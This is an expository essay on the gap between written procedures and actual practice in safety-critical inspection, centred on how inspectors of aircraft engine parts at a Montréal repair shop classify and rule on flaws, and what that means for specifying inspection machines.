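# Work-as-done and work-as-imagined in the automation of safety-critical inspection

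## What inspectors decide, and how a machine for the job gets specified

Inspectors in safety-critical industries examine objects whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft engine parts, welds and railway track, and decide whether each one may enter or stay in service. Most of them still work by hand and eye. *A comprehensive review of robotics-aided aircraft non-destructive inspection towards the smart hangar* (Plastropoulos, Zolotas and Avdelidis, 2025) reports that more than 80% of inspections on large transport aircraft are visual. Engineers have tried to automate the job for over thirty years. A Carnegie Mellon University robot that crawled over aircraft skin on suction cups made its first inspection, of a DC-9, in 1994. The reasons for automating are that experienced inspectors are retiring, new ones take long to train, and all of them miss things. Older studies cited in the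 review put the error rate at 20% to 30% for complex inspections and 32% for visual inspection of aircraft.

Inspection machines are usually designed from written descriptions of the work, which leave out much of what inspectors do. Work-as-imagined is what people who are not doing a job, such as designers, managers and procedure writers, think it involves. Work-as-done is what workers do in particular circumstances, including undocumented adjustments.

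### One blade through a repair shop

When an aircraft engine arrives at a repair shop, mechanics take it apart and send each part through inspection. Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto (2021), in *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design*, describe this process at a plant in Canada, where they spent about 58 hours observing, interviewing and running trials with inspectors and the people who work around them. Their study was part of SARA, a project of companies and universities to automate the inspection and repair of engine parts, starting with three parts out of more than a thousand.

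Ergonomists usually divide the inspection of a part, such as one of the long fan blades at the front of an engine, into five stages: set-up, presentation, search, decision and response.

During set-up, the inspector brings the blade to a workstation and collects a lamp, a magnifying glass, gauges and the documents. The operating procedure lists the steps and the equipment to use, and includes drawings. The engine manual gives the tolerance limits, which are how deep, long or wide a flaw may be before somebody has to repair or reject the part. During presentation, the inspector orients the blade by hand and keeps turning it so that the light falls on it from different angles.

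The inspector first looks over the whole blade for damage bad enough to reject it at once, then searches it area by area with eyes and fingertips. The researchers logged one search minute by minute. At 7:15 the inspector was turning the blade under the spotlights. At 7:16 the inspector stopped scanning and touched one spot. By 7:18 the inspector had found an impact mark near the tip that felt sharp, and at 7:19 fetched a magnifying glass to identify the type of mark.

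The decision stage begins when the inspector uses the magnifying glass. The inspector classifies the flaw, measures or estimates its size, compares it with the limit and decides its status, then resumes searching until there are no more flaws to find. In the response stage, the inspector prescribes any repairs and their order, fills in a damage record, updates the shop's computer system and puts the blade on the right rack.

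The job is less orderly than this outline. Colin Drury, an ergonomist whose studies of aircraft inspection Cabour and colleagues draw on, wrote that "there is no simple step-by-step procedure which will ensure success". He added that inspectors usually cannot tell, while they work, whether they are succeeding. For example, an inspector who passes a cracked blade gets no sign of the mistake at the workstation.

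### Finding a flaw and sentencing it

Even a perfect flaw detector would produce only a list of flaws. The shop also needs sentencing, which means deciding whether to accept, repair or reject a flawed part, and what repair it needs. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (Cabour, Morales-Forero and colleagues, 2021), from the same project, reports that tolerance limits differ with the type of flaw and its place on the blade, so a mark that is acceptable in one zone can be unacceptable in another. Past repairs also matter, because a shop may apply some repair operations only a limited number of times. Inspectors call each flaw acceptable, acceptable with repair, or unacceptable, and from those rulings they work out whether the whole part is serviceable, salvageable or neither.

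Missing a crack, or ruling too leniently on one that was found, can let a part fail in flight and kill people. Needless rejection scraps an expensive component. Needless repair also does harm, though it is easier to overlook, because every polishing removes metal and so shortens the part's life.

The shop has a review board for doubtful parts, made up of experts who are mostly former inspectors or quality technicians. The inspector sends the board a report with the flaw's dimensions, its location and the reasons for rejection. Board members then look into the part's history, consult the engine's manufacturer, ask for laboratory analyses and give the inspector new instructions. This takes time and money, and enough referrals can block the flow of parts through the shop, so inspectors have good reason to refer few parts. A machine that referred every part it could not decide on would probably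 overload the board.

### The main techniques

What an inspector can find depends on the technique, and most shops use several:

- Visual inspection relies on the eye, with a torch, a mirror or a magnifying glass to help.
- A borescope is a thin camera that an inspector feeds into an assembled engine to see the blades without taking the engine apart.
- In dye penetrant inspection a coloured or fluorescent liquid seeps into cracks that are open to the surface and makes them visible once the inspector has cleaned off the excess.
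- In ultrasonic inspection a technician sends high-frequency sound into the part and reads the echoes for flaws inside it; at the engine maker GE Aerospace the part sits under water for this.
- In eddy current inspection a coil sets up electric currents in the metal, and a crack disturbs them.
- An imaging robot moves cameras or optical scanners over the whole surface and stores what they record.

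### From documents to a specification

A team that sets out to automate an inspection usually starts from written maintenance documents. Plastropoulos and colleagues work through an example step by step. Boeing's maintenance planning document for older 737 models lists 31 tasks for a basic check due every 90 days, 600 flying hours or 300 flights, and 24 of them are visual inspections. One concerns the left aileron, a hinged surface on the wing that rolls the aircraft. Its one-line entry lists a visual check of the aileron, its tab and the exposed linkages "for condition and security of installation", and a time of a tenth of an hour.

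Designers use such entries to build a task model, a structured description of a job as steps, inputs and decision rules. The aileron model has four steps, in which the engineer wheels a platform up to the wing, examines the surface and the mechanical parts with a torch, takes notes and photographs, then wheels the platform back and fills in the task card. Designers can build this model without watching an engineer work, because it draws on work-as-prescribed, meaning the job as written down in rules, procedures, checklists and standards, plus a rule of thumb that real inspections take about one and a half times as long as the planning document allows.

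The next step is function allocation, which means deciding which parts of the job go to the machine, which to people and which to both. Here a drone takes over the looking and the record-keeping, the platform is no longer needed, and the engineer still signs the release for the aircraft. A planner can also do this step at a desk, which is a known weakness. According to *Extending System Performance Past the Boundaries of Technical Maturity* (2021), another paper from the Canadian research group, the usual allocation methods do not systematically consider the setting or the work to be done.

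The requirements then quantify the allocation. The drone must fly at 0.1 metres per second and make four passes along an aileron 3 to 3.5 metres long. This takes about four minutes, compared with nine for the engineer. Its software is expected to reach a mean average precision, a score that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false detections, of 0.70 to 0.75.

In their general account of manual inspection, Plastropoulos and colleagues describe engineers walking round the aircraft and touching it. The aileron model contains only a torch and the drone carries only a camera, so touch has been left out. A camera can record that a linkage is in place, but an engineer might learn that it is loose by taking hold of it. The planning document does not show whether engineers do so on this task.

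Some teams consult the people who do the work. In *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process*, Zhu, Ebel and colleagues (2026) designed an advisory system for the repair of industrial gas turbines, which are closely related to jet engines. They interviewed practitioners and collected user stories, which are short statements of what a person in a given role wants from a system. The main result was a requirement that the system make suggestions and leave decisions to the engineers, who wanted to revise its output before it went any further. Interviews like these provide information that a manual lacks, but they are still descriptions of the work given away from where it is done.

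Before the fieldwork on SARA, the automation engineers had little more information than that. Describing the inspector's work to Cabour and colleagues, one engineer said "we imagine he's doing it" in a certain way. The engineers' manager explained that they could rarely do field studies, so they asked the client questions and pieced the answers together. Another engineer had noticed that the engine manual lacks criteria for some classes of flaw, and wanted to know which limit inspectors apply in those cases.

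The last step is a test of accuracy on samples. Rice, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Multi-Camera Inspection System for Aircraft*, built a system of cameras for a hangar's ceiling or walls that looks for flaws on the upper surface of a parked aircraft. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that are right, were 0.85 for missing screws (125 images), 0.89 for cracks (73) and 0.94 for open latches (52). All the images came from a commercial aircraft, and the team used a one-tenth scale model for the public demonstration. The scores measure how well the software recognises these flaws in images. The design involves an inspector only afterwards, to review what the software has flagged, and the evaluation did not include that review. A team can therefore get from the first document to a passed test without having seen an inspection.

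### What current systems cover

A 2019 review of automated inspection systems, which Cabour and colleagues cite, found none that supported the decision stage. The systems searched, and the more advanced ones could also classify what they found. Systems described in 2025 and 2026 do more than this, though most of the effort still goes into search.

The clearest case is the pair of robot arms that GE Aerospace uses to inspect used turbine disks, the heavy rotating parts that hold an engine's turbine blades. Norris (2026) describes them for the company in *Dance of the White Light Robots*. The arms move optical scanners over the disk's entire surface, and the software assigns a number to every dent, crack or patch of corrosion and files it under the part's serial number. A person mounts the disk, starts the system, does another job during the scan and then reviews the results on a screen. That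 person still decides whether to accept, repair or reject the part. Sam Blazek, who leads the work and used to inspect parts himself with a flashlight and a mirror, told Norris that the company needs its inspectors' expertise for this decision.

Most new tools for inspecting assembled engines assist the person holding the borescope. In April 2026 GE Aerospace (2026) and the instrument maker Waygate Technologies released templates that guide inspectors to the recommended views of the high-pressure turbine blades in GEnx engines. The templates follow the tasks in the maintenance manual, put reference images on the borescope's screen and include tools for measuring flaws. They help with presentation and with the measuring part of the decision, and they were specified from documents. Another GE Aerospace tool selects the blade images a technician should review, and it has halved inspection times.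 Pratt & Whitney (2026) announced in July that it had acquired Aiir Innovations, an Amsterdam company whose software assesses borescope video and adjusts its classifications in response to inspectors' feedback. Pratt & Whitney has applied the software to the V2500 airliner engine and completed pilots on two others, the GTF and the F135.

Other techniques show a similar division of labour. GE also applies AI to fluorescent penetrant inspection, according to Aviation Week's *GE Aerospace Advances AI-Powered Blade Inspection Technology*. At the engine-parts maker Avio Aero, software first examines X-ray computed tomography scans of newly printed turbine blades, then certified operators confirm the flaws it flags and deal with false calls (reports of flaws that don't exist). Airbus has added drones to the maintenance manual for its A320 family, but only for finding lightning strikes. Academic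 research leans the same way. Wang (2026), in *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation*, observes that recent detectors for engine blades mainly aim to spot subtle flaws or run efficiently, and that most assume conditions stay much the same.

The system that Zhu and colleagues built goes furthest into sentencing, although the work dates from about 2022 and concerns turbines not used in aircraft. One module uses a machine-readable version of the repair manual to find the repair that matches the flaw measurements an engineer enters. A second handles flaws that the manual omits. It uses a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a chain of simple tests. The team trained it on engineers' past rulings, and it suggests using the part as it is, reworking it or scrapping it. A third module estimates whether the repair is worth its cost,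 with separate rules for each shop floor and customer.

The designers biased the second module towards severity by having it recommend the most severe outcome whose probability is above a threshold. With the threshold at 30%, it would recommend scrapping a part that it gave a 40% chance of being usable as it is, a 22% chance of needing rework and a 38% chance of being scrap. This rule cut the share of suggestions that were milder than the correct ruling from 8.0% to 5.0% and lowered the F1 score by half a point, to 88.5%. The engineer in charge makes the final decision on every part.

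## Task and activity, and four descriptions of the same job

French psychologists were studying the difference between a job as written and the same job as done decades before robots inspected aircraft. Later writers usually trace the distinction to *L'analyse du travail* (Ombredane and Faverge, 1955), which separated the formal task set by an organisation from the informal task a worker makes of it.

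### Task and activity

Ombredane and Faverge came from psychotechnics, the branch of psychology that tested people to match them to jobs. Some of its practitioners had already found they needed to leave the laboratory. As Daniellou (2005) recounts in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, Suzanne Pacaud's efforts to rate and validate tests for the French national railway led her to observe the work in the field.

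Jean-Maurice Lahy, who founded her laboratory, had made the case in 1916 while criticising Frederick Taylor's "scientific management". COFSOH, the committee that advises the French nuclear safety authority on human factors, quotes him in *Développer la sécurité* (2019). Lahy wrote that a researcher studying a carpenter should go to the workshop and look at the lighting, the other tools, the neighbouring workers and the pressure to keep going, rather than just have the carpenter make a few strokes with a plane in a laboratory. Inspection consists of watching for something, and Lahy thought on-site study especially necessary for such jobs because nobody can recreate their conditions artificially.

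Jacques Leplat and Jean-Michel Hoc gave the distinction its best-known form in 1983. The task is the goal and the conditions in which the person must reach it. The activity is what the person puts to work to carry out the task. For the fan blade in the Canadian repair shop, the task is to rule on every flaw with a given lamp, tolerance limits and amount of time. The activity includes turning the blade, feeling its edge, doubting a mark and deciding that the search has gone on long enough.

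Researchers in Leplat's tradition also distinguish the prescribed task, which the organisation sets, from the effective task, which consists of the goals and conditions the worker actually takes into account. If one inspector treats the time allowance as a limit and another treats it as the planning office's guess, they have the same prescribed task but different effective tasks. They will search the same blade differently without either breaking a rule.

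An analyst cannot observe an effective task directly. According to Université de Béjaïa's *Traits généraux de l'analyse du travail*, a set of teaching notes in this tradition, the analyst proposes a model of the task, compares its predictions with observable traces of the activity, and adjusts the model until the predictions fit the traces. A difference between the prescribed and the effective task can mean that the task is too hard, that the worker lacks a skill, or both. According to the notes, analysts should not treat the difference only as a fault, because finding its source is often the quickest way to understand the job.

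COFSOH adds that the prescribed task may not be the task the organisation wants done. Managers often expect workers to adapt an instruction to the circumstances, and would be unhappy with someone who followed it to the letter. This expectation appears in no document, so anyone who specifies a machine from documents can miss it.

### The English-language versions

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods came to a similar view through research on people who run complex machines. *Cognitive systems engineering*, their 1983 paper, reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), set out the approach of that name, which is the study and design of people and machines as one system that perceives, decides and acts. Earlier research had dealt mainly with the physical and physiological side of machine use. Hollnagel and Woods pointed out that operators work from a mental model of the machine, and that every machine's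 design rests on the designer's picture of its operator, so a machine designed from a wrong picture won't suit the people who use it.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, gave a detailed example in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She filmed pairs of first-time users at a copier with an "expert" help system. Its designers had written a plan for each copying job, and the software matched the actions it could detect, such as a button press, to steps in the plan. When users misunderstood an instruction but did something the software could register, the software moved on to the next step, and the users took this as a sign that they were on track. Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource while they act, but that plans do not determine what they do. She compared this to canoeing down rapids, where planning a route is useful but the canoeist depends on paddling skill once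 in the water.

Julian Orr, who studied the technicians who repaired Xerox's machines, argued in *Images of Work* (1998) that the people in charge describe work in ways that differ observably from how others do it. He attributed this to a mistaken idea of technique, which confuses how humans work with how machines work.

English-language writers now usually express this distinction with Hollnagel's later terms, work-as-imagined and work-as-done. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) defines work-as-imagined as the explicit or implicit assumptions people have about how work should be done, and work-as-done as how people actually do it, in one case or routinely. The word "should" covers both what a designer expects an inspector to do and what the designer thinks the inspector ought to do, and a designer can be wrong about the first but right about the second.

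Hollnagel notes that workers also imagine the work. An inspector planning a morning's blades has an egocentric picture, a picture of the inspector's own work, and can correct it within minutes when a blade turns out worse than expected. An allocentric picture is of other people's work, at another time and place, and whoever holds it gets little feedback and has few chances to revise it. The specification of an inspection machine usually rests on an allocentric picture.

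The French pair, task and activity, doesn't exactly match the English pair, work-as-imagined and work-as-done. A task in Leplat's sense includes real conditions, such as bad light, whether or not any manager knows about them, whereas work-as-imagined is a belief that somebody holds. Activity covers more than the visible side of work-as-done, because it also includes what people think, how tired they are and which goals they have settled on. An engineer who took "activity" to mean observable behaviour could film every movement of an inspector's hands and still not know why the inspector stopped searching at a particular point.

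English-language writers mostly compare how two groups of people picture the work, while French ergonomists tend to study how one person turns an instruction into a job that person can do. Daniellou traces the French idea of activity to a mixture of Soviet psychology and earlier French thought. He reports that people at international meetings often react to it with "a form of irritated curiosity", which he blames on the poor state of French ergonomists' publications in English.

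### How four descriptions feed one another

Steven Shorrock, a psychologist who works on the safety of European air traffic control, extended the pair of work-as-imagined and work-as-done to four varieties of work by adding work-as-prescribed and work-as-disclosed. Shorrock (2020), *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, defines work-as-disclosed as whatever people say or write about work, whether or not they do it themselves. For design, the important part is the simplified or incomplete accounts that workers give outsiders. In a passage that appears in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019), Shorrock says the four varieties overlap, but not completely.

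The four descriptions affect one another, and they can do so in a way that keeps an impractical policy in place. Craig McIlhenny, a surgeon, gives an example in his contribution to HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017). Operating theatres that use lasers need a written safety policy. A laser protection supervisor at a distant site, who doesn't know how the local team works, usually writes it when the hospital buys the laser, and nobody updates it. The supervisor's imagined work therefore becomes the prescribed work. Where the policy is impractical, the team develops workarounds, and the work done moves away from the work prescribed. When the supervisor visits, the team gives assurances that everyone follows the rules to the letter. The disclosed work then matches the imagined work, so the supervisor has no reason to change the policy. If an accident follows, the hospital holds the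 team to rules that were already defunct.

Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023) observe in *The importance of understanding work-as-done* that managers who used to do the job themselves may picture it as it was in their day. Paperwork can lose its connection to the work. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor, reports in HindSight that his organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines, of which 28% were out of date and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, including by their own authors. A completed form is also a kind of disclosure. British hospitals apparently use a surgical safety checklist on every patient, and managers assume that this means staff carry out the checks. Alastair Williamson, an anaesthetist, writes that teams use it very differently and that it can become a box-ticking exercise.

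The four descriptions do not always disagree. *Whose Work is it Anyway?* (Shorrock, 2019) describes seven typical patterns, including "congruence", where people do the work as prescribed. In "taboo", the work done differs from what people disclose and usually from what others imagine. In "defunct", a rule still exists but people no longer follow it.

### Errors, violations, workarounds and tacit knowledge

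Work-as-done is a neutral term for everything people do on the job, whether skilled, careless, compliant or forbidden. It therefore overlaps with several narrower ideas but is not the same as any of them.

An error is an action that fails to do what the person meant to do. Errors are part of work-as-done, and sometimes a whole profession makes the same one. Ken Spearpoint, a nurse, describes in HindSight how doctors resuscitating a patient almost always force too much air or oxygen into the lungs. International guidelines warn against it, training covers it, and anaesthetists can explain, when asked, why it does harm. The doctors do it unintentionally, without noticing at the time and usually without recognising it afterwards.

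A rule violation requires a rule and a departure from it that the person could in principle recognise. For example, an anonymous pharmacist told HindSight that hospital staff who are short of time sometimes prepare injections early, although the guidelines require them to prepare each one immediately before giving it. If the engine manual gives no limit for a class of flaw, an inspector who has to judge such a flaw cannot violate a limit, however unusual the ruling. COFSOH stresses that this kind of discretion is part of the prescription. Airlines instruct pilots in certain cases to land "as soon as possible", and a crew that works out what is possible is following the instruction.

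Outcomes also affect what people call a violation. Alistair Hellewell, an anaesthetist, describes how, during surgery on a burst abdominal artery, staff commonly shorten standard procedures written for non-emergency work. Investigators may reprimand them for this if the patient does badly, but often nobody records it if the patient does well. The work is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to describe it before judging it.

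Thompson and colleagues define workarounds as ways of getting a task done by going round barriers in the work system. Every workaround is work-as-done, but much work-as-done involves no barrier. *The archetypes of human work* (Shorrock, 2017) lists workarounds alongside adjustments, variations, trade-offs and compromises, many of which insiders stop noticing.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down and may be unable to state. It is an ability, which an inspector has even while asleep, whereas work-as-done is what happens on a given shift with a given part. Practices often depart from written guidelines without being tacit. The staff who prepare injections early, for example, could easily explain what they do. An inspector may also rely on tacit knowledge while following every line of a procedure, for instance when tilting a blade so that a shallow dent casts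 a shadow.

### Four hard cases

Work-as-done is whatever workers actually do, including following the procedure exactly. But even exact compliance involves more than the text. COFSOH points out that people who write instructions assume a reader with certain training and experience, and leave out what that reader will find obvious. It compares a procedure to a computer program that calls subroutines from the worker's professional memory. Trade unions exploit this when they call a work-to-rule, in which members do only what the rules require and the workplace slows down. A designer who sees perfect compliance should therefore still ask what the worker is adding to the procedure.

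A procedure based on careful observation of good workers is a better procedure, but it is still work-as-prescribed, because its purpose is to tell people what to do. Suppose a technical writer watches three inspectors run a thumbnail along a blade's front edge and writes this down as a step. The step leaves out whatever made the inspectors do it on those blades and press harder on one of them. Later inspectors may follow the step where it is useless, or do something else once the shop starts to receive a new type of blade. The procedure matches real work most closely on the day of observation, and keeping it accurate requires observing the work again.

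Workers cannot describe some of their practices. These practices are work-as-done but not work-as-disclosed, even though nobody is hiding anything. Shorrock lists not knowing about the work, difficulty in communicating it and fear of the consequences as reasons why the two differ, and only fear implies that the speaker is holding back. Daniellou describes another reason, drawn from the psychiatrist Christophe Dejours. Workers in unbearable conditions develop defences, alone and as a group, that change how they perceive the situation. They may then leave a danger out of an honest account because they have stopped seeing it. Asking more politely or promising anonymity helps when workers are afraid, but not in these cases. Someone has to watch the work, and perhaps then ask about what they saw.

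The last case is the researcher's own record. Researchers at the Canadian plant logged a search minute by minute. The log records that the inspector stopped at 7:16 to touch one spot, but not what the fingertip felt. Shorrock (2020), in *Proxies for work-as-done*, says that practically every attempt to understand or change work relies on stand-ins like this and never deals with the work itself. Hollnagel partly concedes the point by defining work-as-done as "(descriptions of)" how people do something. Braithwaite, Wears and Hollnagel (2017), in *Resilient Health Care, Volume 3*, even count researchers among the people who imagine work, along with managers and software designers.

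That seems too strong for a record made on the spot. The researcher chose what to record and may have influenced the work by being there, as the laser supervisor did, but did not imagine it. It is safer to keep the term "work-as-done" for the event and treat the log as a description that other people can check against further events. When a designer who was not there fills the log's gaps with guesses and builds from the result, the designer is again relying on work-as-imagined, though it is better informed than before.

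### Whether the gap can close

If even a researcher's log is incomplete, nobody can expect a procedure or a specification to match the work fully. Hollnagel holds that it is impossible "in practice as well as in principle" to prescribe work precisely. His reasons and COFSOH's combine into an argument with five premises:

1. Anyone who describes a job in advance, or from somewhere else, has to assume the conditions in which people will do it.
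2. Real conditions vary, and in most industries nobody can hold them within narrow limits.
3. No usable text can list every condition and the right response to it.
4. Workers therefore complete the description themselves, and do so differently as the conditions, and their own state, change.
5. Anyone who corrects the description to match the work finds that the work moves on.

It follows that some difference will always remain, although people can make it smaller by paying attention to what happens on the job.

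Hollnagel calls the assumed conditions of the first premise the "World-as-Imagined". The second premise is empirical, and he allows exceptions. Makers of computer chips and medicines spend heavily to come close to full control because small discrepancies are so expensive for them. The nuclear industry tries to anticipate everything but failed to do so at Fukushima in 2011. COFSOH notes that the plant's designers had planned for a magnitude 7.9 earthquake and 5.7-metre waves, but the earthquake was magnitude 9.0 and the waves reached 14 metres. The operators had to improvise, and their decisions prevented a worse disaster.

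The third premise supports the words "in principle". It would hold even in a perfectly steady workplace, because every instruction contains words and actions that could themselves be explained by further instructions. COFSOH argues that a text with nothing left implicit would be endless, and that nobody would read it. A very detailed rule also fits fewer situations. Writers can avoid these problems by stating the goal instead of the movements, but then the worker has to decide how to reach it, and the gap reappears.

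The fifth premise explains why better paperwork isn't enough. Hollnagel describes work-as-done as "a moving target", and the people who write descriptions get information that is late, incomplete and partly obsolete. He therefore rejects both forcing workers to comply with the description and rewriting the description until it matches the work. He wants managers to find out what shapes the work and keep its variability "within acceptable limits". Somebody still has to set those limits, and doing so is a form of prescription, so his remedy leaves a place for rules, though he says little about this.

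The argument shows that there is always a gap, but not that the gap is large or matters in any given job. The steps for putting a finished blade on the right rack, for example, may leave out almost nothing important. The argument also gives no reason to think that the workers' version is better. Whether it is better depends on the practice.

A harsher objection is that terms with such varied meanings can't guide anybody. Work-as-imagined can mean a designer's guess, a manager's memory, a norm or a worker's own plan for the day. Shorrock's list has grown from four varieties to nine, with additions such as "work-as-measured" and "work-as-judged". And if work-as-imagined always differs from work-as-done, a consultant who reports a gap has found nothing new. The French terms have the same problem, according to Hubault and Bourgeois, who argue in *Disputes sur l'ergonomie de la tâche et de l'activité*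 that ergonomists only pretend to agree on what "activity" means, and that the pretence hides serious disagreement about their own role in changing working conditions.

As a complaint about how people use the vocabulary, this is largely fair. "There is a gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done" is true of every workplace and doesn't help an engineer decide what to build. But particular gaps can be tested, as Leplat's tradition recommends. For example, an observer in a hangar can find out whether engineers doing the aileron check take hold of the linkages or only look at them. If engineers on many aircraft only look, the task model is right on that point, and a drone with a camera loses no information there. If they regularly tug the linkage, the specification has left out a source of information. The general argument gives the designers a reason to send the observer, but they can't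 use it to predict what the observer will find.

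## What inspectors of aircraft engine parts do beyond the procedure

The Montréal repair shop where researchers logged the search of a fan blade belongs to Rolls-Royce and employs about 1,050 people. The fullest account of its inspectors' work is Cabour's doctoral thesis, *Reconcevoir le travail dans des logiques de collaboration humain-technologie* (2023), which includes the journal article Cabour wrote with Élise Ledoux and Samuel Bassetto. Rolls-Royce started the automation project in Britain in 2011. Its Canadian branch took the project over under the name SARA and at first wanted a machine that would do the whole inspection, including sentencing, for fan blades, turbine disks and high-pressure turbine shafts. After comparing the inspectors' work with what the machine could do, the team planned a machine that would help inspectors instead.

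### How the researchers studied the work

The researchers first read the standard procedures, the engine manual and the shop's own instructions to learn what the job is supposed to involve. They then did a 16-month field study on the shop floor. Twelve inspectors took part, with experience ranging from less than a year to more than 15 years. The researchers spent 43 hours with them in 11 observations (18.5 hours), 26 interviews (13.5 hours) and six experiments (11 hours). They spent about 15 more hours with people who work alongside the inspectors, such as polishers, production planners, engineers and members of the review board.

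In four observations, a researcher followed an inspector without interrupting and noted where the inspector looked, how they turned the part and who came over to talk. In the other seven, inspectors thought aloud while they worked on parts that would go back into engines. The researchers asked them how they had reached a decision and whether they could have done anything else. Afterwards, the researchers went through notes or recordings with the inspectors and asked about particular moments, because people often stop noticing habits that have become automatic.

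Factory engineers asked two experienced inspectors to map the flaws in five parts that the shop had withdrawn from production, four fan blades and one shaft. The maps recorded each flaw's length, width and depth, and the ruling on it. Three experienced inspectors then examined the blades while thinking aloud, and one did the same with the shaft. Because the researchers already knew the location of each flaw and the earlier ruling on it, they could question an inspector closely at the moment of decision. They also withheld some of the usual information to see how the inspector coped.

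The experiments gave more detail than the observations but were somewhat less realistic, since nobody was waiting for the part. The maps could have served as a rough answer key, based on two colleagues' judgement, but the researchers used them to question inspectors rather than score them. The study therefore describes how inspectors decide but does not measure how often they are right.

### Where practice departs from the procedure

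The researchers present their main result as a table that lists the steps in the written procedure beside what inspectors systematically add. They label the procedure column work-as-imagined, although written steps are, strictly speaking, work-as-prescribed.

At set-up, the procedure tells inspectors to collect the relevant information and check which repairs the part has already had. Inspectors have to work out which information is relevant and which version of the procedure applies. Workers engrave a mark on the metal after certain repairs and also record them in the shop's computer system, and inspectors compare the marks with the computer records. They also make sure that a life-limited part has not reached its maximum number of flight hours or flights.

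The only addition the table lists for the search is wiping the part with a rag if it is dusty. The procedures specify what counts as a flaw but seldom explain how to carry out a task, so inspectors have few search instructions to depart from. They still do more than the procedures describe, such as looking for old polishing marks as they search, because an earlier repair can rule out another in the same place.

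Most of the entries concern the decision. The procedure requires inspectors to identify the type of flaw, and they first check whether the documents have a name for it. They consider whether it could grow in service and become dangerous. They also try to work out its cause from its type, its position and what they know about the engine. If the damage keeps recurring and seems to have happened in the shop rather than in flight, they can warn the manufacturing engineers that one of the shop's processes is at fault. A system that only compares flaws with limits would not do this.

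The procedure also requires inspectors to identify the zone a flaw lies in, but a flaw can cross the line between two zones. Inspectors then apply the stricter of the two zones' limits. For example, if one zone allows a depth of 0.010 inches and its neighbour allows 0.004, a flaw 0.006 inches deep on the boundary fails, even if most of it lies in the more tolerant zone. Some areas aren't defined in the documents, and inspectors call them grey. According to *Extending System Performance Past the Boundaries of Technical Maturity*, inspectors have to reject a flaw of any size in a grey area.

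The procedure covers measurement in one line. In practice, a flaw may be too narrow or too awkwardly placed for one reading to be reliable, so inspectors measure it several times and take the average. They also judge whether the tip of the depth gauge has reached the lowest point, and estimate the depth when they doubt that it has. Averaging reduces random scatter, but it cannot correct for a gauge that stops short of the bottom, which gives too small a depth every time and so favours accepting the part. Cabour and colleagues report that when the gauge is worn, inspectors may stop trusting its reading, especially in a critical area of the part, and may send the part to the review board for an accurate measurement.

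When inspectors prescribe repairs, they check that the repair is permitted on this part and that the part hasn't already had it the maximum number of times. If necessary, they measure the metal's thickness to make sure enough will remain after polishing. They circle the flaws with a highlighter and write notes for whoever does the repair.

The table lists these additions as systematic but does not show how many of the 12 inspectors made each one. It is good evidence that the practices exist in this shop but weaker evidence of how uniform they are.

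### How inspectors tell a nick from a dent

Nicks and dents are both left by something striking the blade, and they can look alike. Inspectors tell them apart largely by touch, using a fingertip or a stylus, a thin pointed tool they draw across the mark. Cabour's team collected the distinguishing signs from the shop's documents and from inspectors who thought aloud.

| What the inspector checks | Nick | Dent |
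|---|---|---|
| Edge of the mark, with a fingertip | Sharp, "catchy" | Smooth, "soft" |
| Bottom of the mark, with a stylus | Sharp | Rounded |
| Metal around the rim | Usually raised | Rarely raised |
| Overall shape | Shallow and uneven | Deep and uniform |
| Effect of the impact | Pushes metal upwards and may remove some | Presses metal sideways and removes none |

In the logged blade search, the inspector guessed that a mark was a nick because its edge was sharp. Under the magnifying glass, the metal around the rim was raised, which the inspector called typical.

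The distinction matters because a sharp-bottomed mark concentrates stress, and cracks tend to start where stress is concentrated. On the fan blade, the two types of flaw have the same limits in the less critical zones but different limits in the critical ones, which include the root, where the blade fits into the disk. Where the limits are the same, an inspector may skip classifying the flaw. The ruling is the same for either type, though anyone comparing the inspector's work with the procedure would see a missed step.

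The researchers call these signs "fuzzy criteria". Raised metal is common with nicks and uncommon with dents, but checking for it isn't enough to tell them apart, so inspectors weigh several signs together with where on the blade each flaw tends to occur. The full chart covers 16 types of flaw for this one part.

According to studies that Cabour cites, sight supplies an estimated 80% to 90% of the information in an inspection. The rest isn't spread evenly over the job. Inspectors use touch where their eyes leave them in doubt, for instance on blade edges, where one of SARA's engineers said that damage did not always show in the system's images. In recent aircraft maintenance studies that Cabour also cites, inspectors who used both sight and touch did better than those who used sight alone.

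### The step that the procedures leave out

By this point the inspector knows what the flaw is, where it is and how big it is, but still has to do more than look up the limit and compare. Cabour and his co-authors found a separate step, which they call interpretation and which doesn't appear in the procedures. The inspector has to find all the other information that bears on this flaw in this part, work out which of it applies, and settle any conflicts.

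The upper edge of a fan blade may be polished only once. Inspectors know, although it isn't in the procedure for this step, that the shop routinely schedules finishing work that removes marks between 0.005 and 0.020 inches deep (about 0.13 to 0.51 millimetres). They check the repair plan, and if it already includes this work, a mark in that range will disappear anyway and the inspector can save the one polishing. A deeper mark may need its own repair.

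One repair can also require others. After polishing an edge, the shop has to peen the blade, bombarding the surface with small beads so that it resists cracking, and then burnish it by rolling a hard ball over it. A blade may undergo ceramic peening only seven times. If two blades have identical nicks within the repair limits, but one has had six peenings and the other seven, the first goes to the polisher and the second to the review board. An inspector who compared only the nicks with the manual would miss this difference.

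The inspector may also have to consider more than the part itself. The decision on the turbine shaft depends partly on what another inspector has decided about the disk next to it. Instructions come from the engine's manufacturer, the shop and sometimes the customer, and they can conflict. A part that is acceptable under the manufacturer's manual may still be rejected under a local procedure.

The manual's writers could not have included this step. They knew the limits, but not how often a particular blade had been peened, what was on its repair plan that morning or what had happened to the neighbouring disk. Those facts are available together only at the inspector's workstation. A better manual could list the facts to look for, but inspectors would still have to make the ruling.

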